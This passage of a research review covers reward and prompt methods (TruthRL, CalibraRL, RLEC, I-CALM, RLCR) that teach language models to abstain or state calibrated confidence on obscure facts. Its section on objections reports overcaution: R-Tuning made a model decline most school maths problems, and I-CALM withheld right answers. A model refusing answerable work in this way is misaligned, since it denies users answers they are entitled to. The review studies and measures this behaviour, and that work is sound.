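Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on trivia questions, replacing the answers to unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The model then used the phrase more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead gave the phrase to the same number of examples chosen at random, the model used it about equally often regardless of how familiar the question was. Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. When a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions if 3 points were also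 deducted for abstaining, and abstained if none were.

Blind guessing and feature borrowing should produce different answers. A model that guesses blindly gives the same answer to every unfamiliar question, so it should answer "Sweden" as often for obscure writers whose common neighbour is Russian as for those whose neighbour is Swedish, and the borrowing rate defined earlier would be zero. If the model borrows, its answer should change with the neighbour. Kang and colleagues' experiments can't show which explanation is right, because the letter B is not a feature of anything, and on the trivia questions they counted wrong answers without comparing them with the answers for similar subjects. The errors that depended little on the subject's name, such as placing an obscure person's birth in Portland, fit blind guessing better.

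Both accounts could be partly right. Fine-tuning may determine whether a model attempts an unfamiliar question, and the answer it gives may then come from a similar, more common thing. In that case, new fine-tuning labels could stop a model from giving borrowed answers without weakening the associations that produce them.

### Methods that reward abstention

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest version of the answer-or-abstain reward, with *L* = 1. The neutral score for abstaining matters because training compares several responses to the same question. If wrong answers and abstentions both scored −1, training would not favour abstaining on questions the model never gets right. On CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents, a model trained this way answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% wrongly. Rewarding abstention with half a point cut wrong answers to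 15.8% but also cut right answers to 50.5%. Penalising abstention by half a point raised wrong answers to 26.9% and right answers to 57.7%. The shares of right answers are calculated from the reported scores.

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts both parts of this reward. The penalty for a wrong answer is larger if the model gave that answer a high probability. The score for abstaining rises when most of the model's attempted answers to the same question are wrong. The model can therefore lose points by abstaining on a question it usually gets right.

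He and colleagues let the user choose the threshold. The prompt gives a target accuracy for the questions the model answers, and training sets the penalty for wrong answers to match. For a target of 75%, the penalty is *L* = 3. Other researchers had tried this earlier, but their model behaved much the same whatever the target. He and colleagues traced the failure to a standard step that divides the rewards for each question by their spread. If half the responses to a question are wrong and half are abstentions, the wrong answers end up with a score of −1 and the abstentions with +1, whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. Their method, RLEC, leaves out that step and scales down the rewards for high targets to keep training stable. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, a model with 4 billion parameters abstained on 49% of questions instead of 19%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68%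 to 81%, which was still 9 points below the target.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes only the prompt. The prompt tells the model that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4, so answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 70% likely to be right. It also asks the model how confident it is and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each "I don't know", the model has to give its best guess, which shows whether it withheld a right or wrong answer.

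These are the main results, with some figures calculated from the published ones:

| Method and test | Compared with | Right answers | Wrong answers or calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, questions about supplied passages | Training on correctness alone | 63.0% to 62.1% | Calibration error from 37 points to 3 |
| RLCR, six other question sets | Training on correctness alone | 53.9% to 56.2% | Calibration error from 46 points to 21 |
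| TruthRL, four factual question sets, no documents | The original model | 32.1% to 31.0% | Wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% |
| CalibraRL, three question sets with retrieved passages | The original model | 32.9% to 36.0% | Wrong answers from 30.7% to 14.2%; calibration error from 30 points to 22 |
| RLEC, eight question sets | Training on correctness alone | 47.1% to 46.6% when the model must answer | Average shortfall below the target from 15 points to 11 |
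| I-CALM, PopQA | A plain prompt | 45% to 36% | Wrong answers from 51% to 20% |

The TruthRL result is encouraging because the model gave far fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones, so it must have abstained mostly where it would have been wrong. I-CALM withheld more right answers. Its figures in the table are for GPT-5 mini, where the full I-CALM prompt did slightly worse than simply asking the model for its confidence and dropping the least confident answers. With the same number of answers given, 35.5% were wrong with I-CALM and 32.3% with the simpler method. I-CALM did better than that method on the other two models tested.

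CalibraRL's advantage over TruthRL depends on the model. With Llama 3 8B, its rates of wrong and right answers were both about 6 points lower than TruthRL's, so the main difference was that it answered fewer questions. With Qwen 2.5 7B, it gave fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones.

Calibration also transfers imperfectly to new kinds of question. On other question sets, RLCR's calibration error was 21 points, much lower than the 46 points from ordinary training but still large. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) compares reinforcement learning with a separate selector that decides whether to show the answers of an unchanged model. On trivia, the selector showed answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter based on the original model's confidence showed answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those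 were wrong. Varying the reinforcement learning had no clear effect, though each run used only 504 questions. On a second question set, the selector scored below zero, so abstaining on everything would have been better.

### Results on obscure facts

RLEC's tests include the obscure questions of SimpleQAVerified. When it had to answer, the 4-billion-parameter model got about 5% of them right. With RLEC, the accuracy of the model's answers fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average, compared with 39 for training on correctness alone and 40 for RLCR. A model that was right 5% of the time at every target would fall short by about 40. So none of the three training methods gave the model much ability to pick out the obscure facts it knew. RLEC lost only half as many points overall as training on correctness alone, but apparently because the model answered less often, not because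 it chose better which questions to answer.

AA-Omniscience is a severe test for a small model, since its questions were chosen partly because larger models got them wrong. The 30-billion-parameter version of RLEC was right 20% of the time when it had to answer. It fell short of its targets by 21 points, compared with about 28 if it had not been selective at all, so it was to some extent choosing which questions to answer.

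Zong and colleagues split PopQA by Wikipedia page views and tested the full I-CALM prompt on the most popular and least popular thirds of the facts. They compared it with a prompt in which they asked for the model's confidence and announced only the points for right and wrong answers. The full prompt lowered GPT-5 mini's error rate on the questions it answered by 11.1 percentage points for common facts and 11.9 for rare ones. For GPT-4o mini, the reductions were 5.3 and 7.8 percentage points. But more than half of GPT-5 mini's answers about rare facts were still wrong.

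Calibration also remained much worse on rare facts than on common ones. With the full prompt, the expected calibration error of the answers GPT-5 mini gave was 7.6 points on common facts and 25.1 on rare ones. With the simpler prompt, it was 8.1 and 22.2. Abstaining eliminated many wrong answers but did not improve calibration on the remaining answers about rare facts.

None of these results shows whether the methods reduce borrowing, because a model could abstain whenever a subject is obscure and still borrow in every answer it gives.

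### Aiming the training at borrowed features

Developers could adapt these rewards to borrowing in several ways. The ideas that follow are proposals, and the experiments above did not test them.

Training could use matched pairs of rare targets, one typical of its category and one an exception. For example, a pair might be two equally obscure writers with Swedish names, one born in Sweden and the other in Finland. The training text would mention them equally often and state each birthplace the same number of times. A model that abstained on every obscure writer would treat the two alike, and to get more reward it would have to use what the text says about each one.

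Training on equal numbers of typical members and exceptions would teach the model the wrong odds, though. In the invented group of birds, 95% of species have a pale eye-ring. If half the birds in training lacked one, the model would learn to give an unknown species only a 50% chance of having one. Weighting each typical bird 19 times as heavily as each exception would restore the right odds, but would also weaken the emphasis on exceptions that the pairs were meant to provide. One solution might be to use equal weights when rewarding answers for which the model has direct evidence, and the 19-to-1 weights when training its confidence in its other answers.

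Developers could also group training questions by the rarity of their targets and give the rare groups more weight in the reward. If rare targets with a close common neighbour make up 2% of the questions, the model's errors on them have little influence on training. Giving that group a quarter of the weight should make the model learn about it sooner, as extra weight on rare digits did for an image classifier. The Brier penalty already favours the right confidence for every answer, so the extra weight would mainly change what the model learns first. As when measuring calibration, the groups should not depend on the correct answer.

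A third proposal is to have models state the basis of an answer. Instead of "yellow", a model could answer "probably yellow, inferred from related species". A reader would then know that the answer might be wrong if the species is an exception, and which comparison to check. RLCR comes close, since its models write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence. Leaving out the analysis raised calibration error from 3 points to 9 on the passage questions. But the correctness and Brier terms don't score whether the analysis is true.

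If a model were penalized less for mistakes in answers it labels as inferred, it would learn to use the label when it is moderately confident, whether or not it inferred the answer. Suppose an unlabelled answer earns 1 point if right and loses 3 if wrong, a labelled answer earns 0.8 or loses 1, and abstaining earns 0. The model would score best by abstaining when its chance of being right is below 56%, using the label between 56% and 91%, and answering without it above 91%. It would still offer many useful guesses, but it would omit the label from an eye-ring it inferred with 95% confidence and add it to a fact it recalled with only moderate confidence.

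To reward a model for correctly reporting whether it recalled or inferred an answer, developers need cases where they know which it did. They could train it on text about invented people, as in the proposed experiment with two invented towns, and omit some birthplaces so that the model can only infer them. The model could state the probability that it recalled each answer, and a second Brier penalty could score that number. The text should include birthplaces for some people it rarely mentions and omit them for some it mentions often. Otherwise, the model may learn to write "inferred" for every unfamiliar name.

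### Objections to this kind of training

The most serious objection is that a reward can't give a model information it lacks. If nothing inside the model distinguishes an exception from a typical case, it does best under the Brier score by stating the same confidence for both, such as the 63% in the invented test. The results on SimpleQA Verified are consistent with this, and He and colleagues note that errors there often come from missing knowledge, which limits how much confidence control can help.

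Still, a model's stated confidence doesn't always reflect the information available to it. In the RLCR study, the model trained on correctness alone stated confidences with an AUROC of 0.50 on the passage questions, no better than guessing. A separate classifier trained to judge the same model's answers reached 0.66, and RLCR reached 0.69. So most of RLCR's gain was already available from the question and answer. The same would be true of borrowed answers only if a model's hidden states separate recalled from inferred answers, which these tests did not measure.

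Another worry is that a model will learn to hedge on every rare subject. R-Tuning, an older method, teaches a model to answer "I don't know" to training questions that it can't answer. After Wei and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B using factual questions, the model declined 91.3% of a set of school maths problems, and the share it got right fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. A model trained with TruthRL got 84.6% of the same problems right, so this extreme result is avoidable.

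I-CALM shows a milder form of the problem. Its full prompt made GPT-5 mini withhold more of its right answers than the simpler prompt did, by about 18 percentage points on rare facts and 14 on common ones. With the same full prompt, GPT-4o mini withheld a smaller share of its right answers about rare facts (15%) than about common ones (19%), and it caught more of its errors on rare facts. Models therefore don't inevitably hedge more on rare subjects, but researchers have to measure this hedging separately from the fall in wrong answers.

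Even well-judged abstention can lose useful inferences. On the 200 rare targets with a close neighbour, the model in the invented test gives 126 right answers and 74 wrong ones. With a penalty of *L* = 3, answering them all loses 96 points, so a model that can tell only that a target belongs to this group should abstain on all 200. That would avoid 74 errors but withhold 126 right answers. With *L* = 1, answering them all gains 52 points. The right penalty depends on the use. A birdwatcher may welcome a guess that is right 63% of the time, while someone adding records to a scientific database may not.

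A prompt may not be a reliable way to set that penalty. Zong and colleagues used a version of the I-CALM prompt without the five principles and raised the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. With that penalty, a model should answer only when it is more than 99.4% confident, but GPT-5 mini still answered about 69% of the questions, the same as before.

### Looking the answer up instead

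A model that can look up a rare subject may not need to infer anything about it. Wei and colleagues tested two untrained models with retrieval, in which a system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Average accuracy over four question sets rose from 32.1% to 37.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 22.7% to 38.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Retrieval didn't always reduce errors. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 46.5%, but Llama's rose from 53.1% to 54.1% because it abstained less often when it had documents. After TruthRL training, Llama with retrieval answered 44.4% of questions correctly and 18.8% wrongly. Before CalibraRL training, the models Zhang and colleagues used were also overconfident with five retrieved passages in the prompt. Their calibration errors were 43 and 51 points on questions that needed facts from several documents.

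A search for a rare subject may find nothing, or it may find a page about a similar, more common one. In the second case, retrieval could increase the borrowing it was meant to replace. A page about red-winged blackbirds in the prompt could make a model more likely to give an oriole red shoulders, much as an unrelated sentence about Honda led a model to answer "Japanese".

Training can help a model notice that the documents don't contain the answer. To teach this, Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of their passage questions and left irrelevant ones in place. Calibration error on these questions fell to 3 points, far lower than on the other question sets. A missing paragraph is easier to detect than a gap in what a model learned, because the evidence is in the prompt. A system could therefore search first, answer from a document about the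 target if it finds one, and otherwise label its answer as inferred or abstain. It would still have to infer the features of a species that nobody has described.
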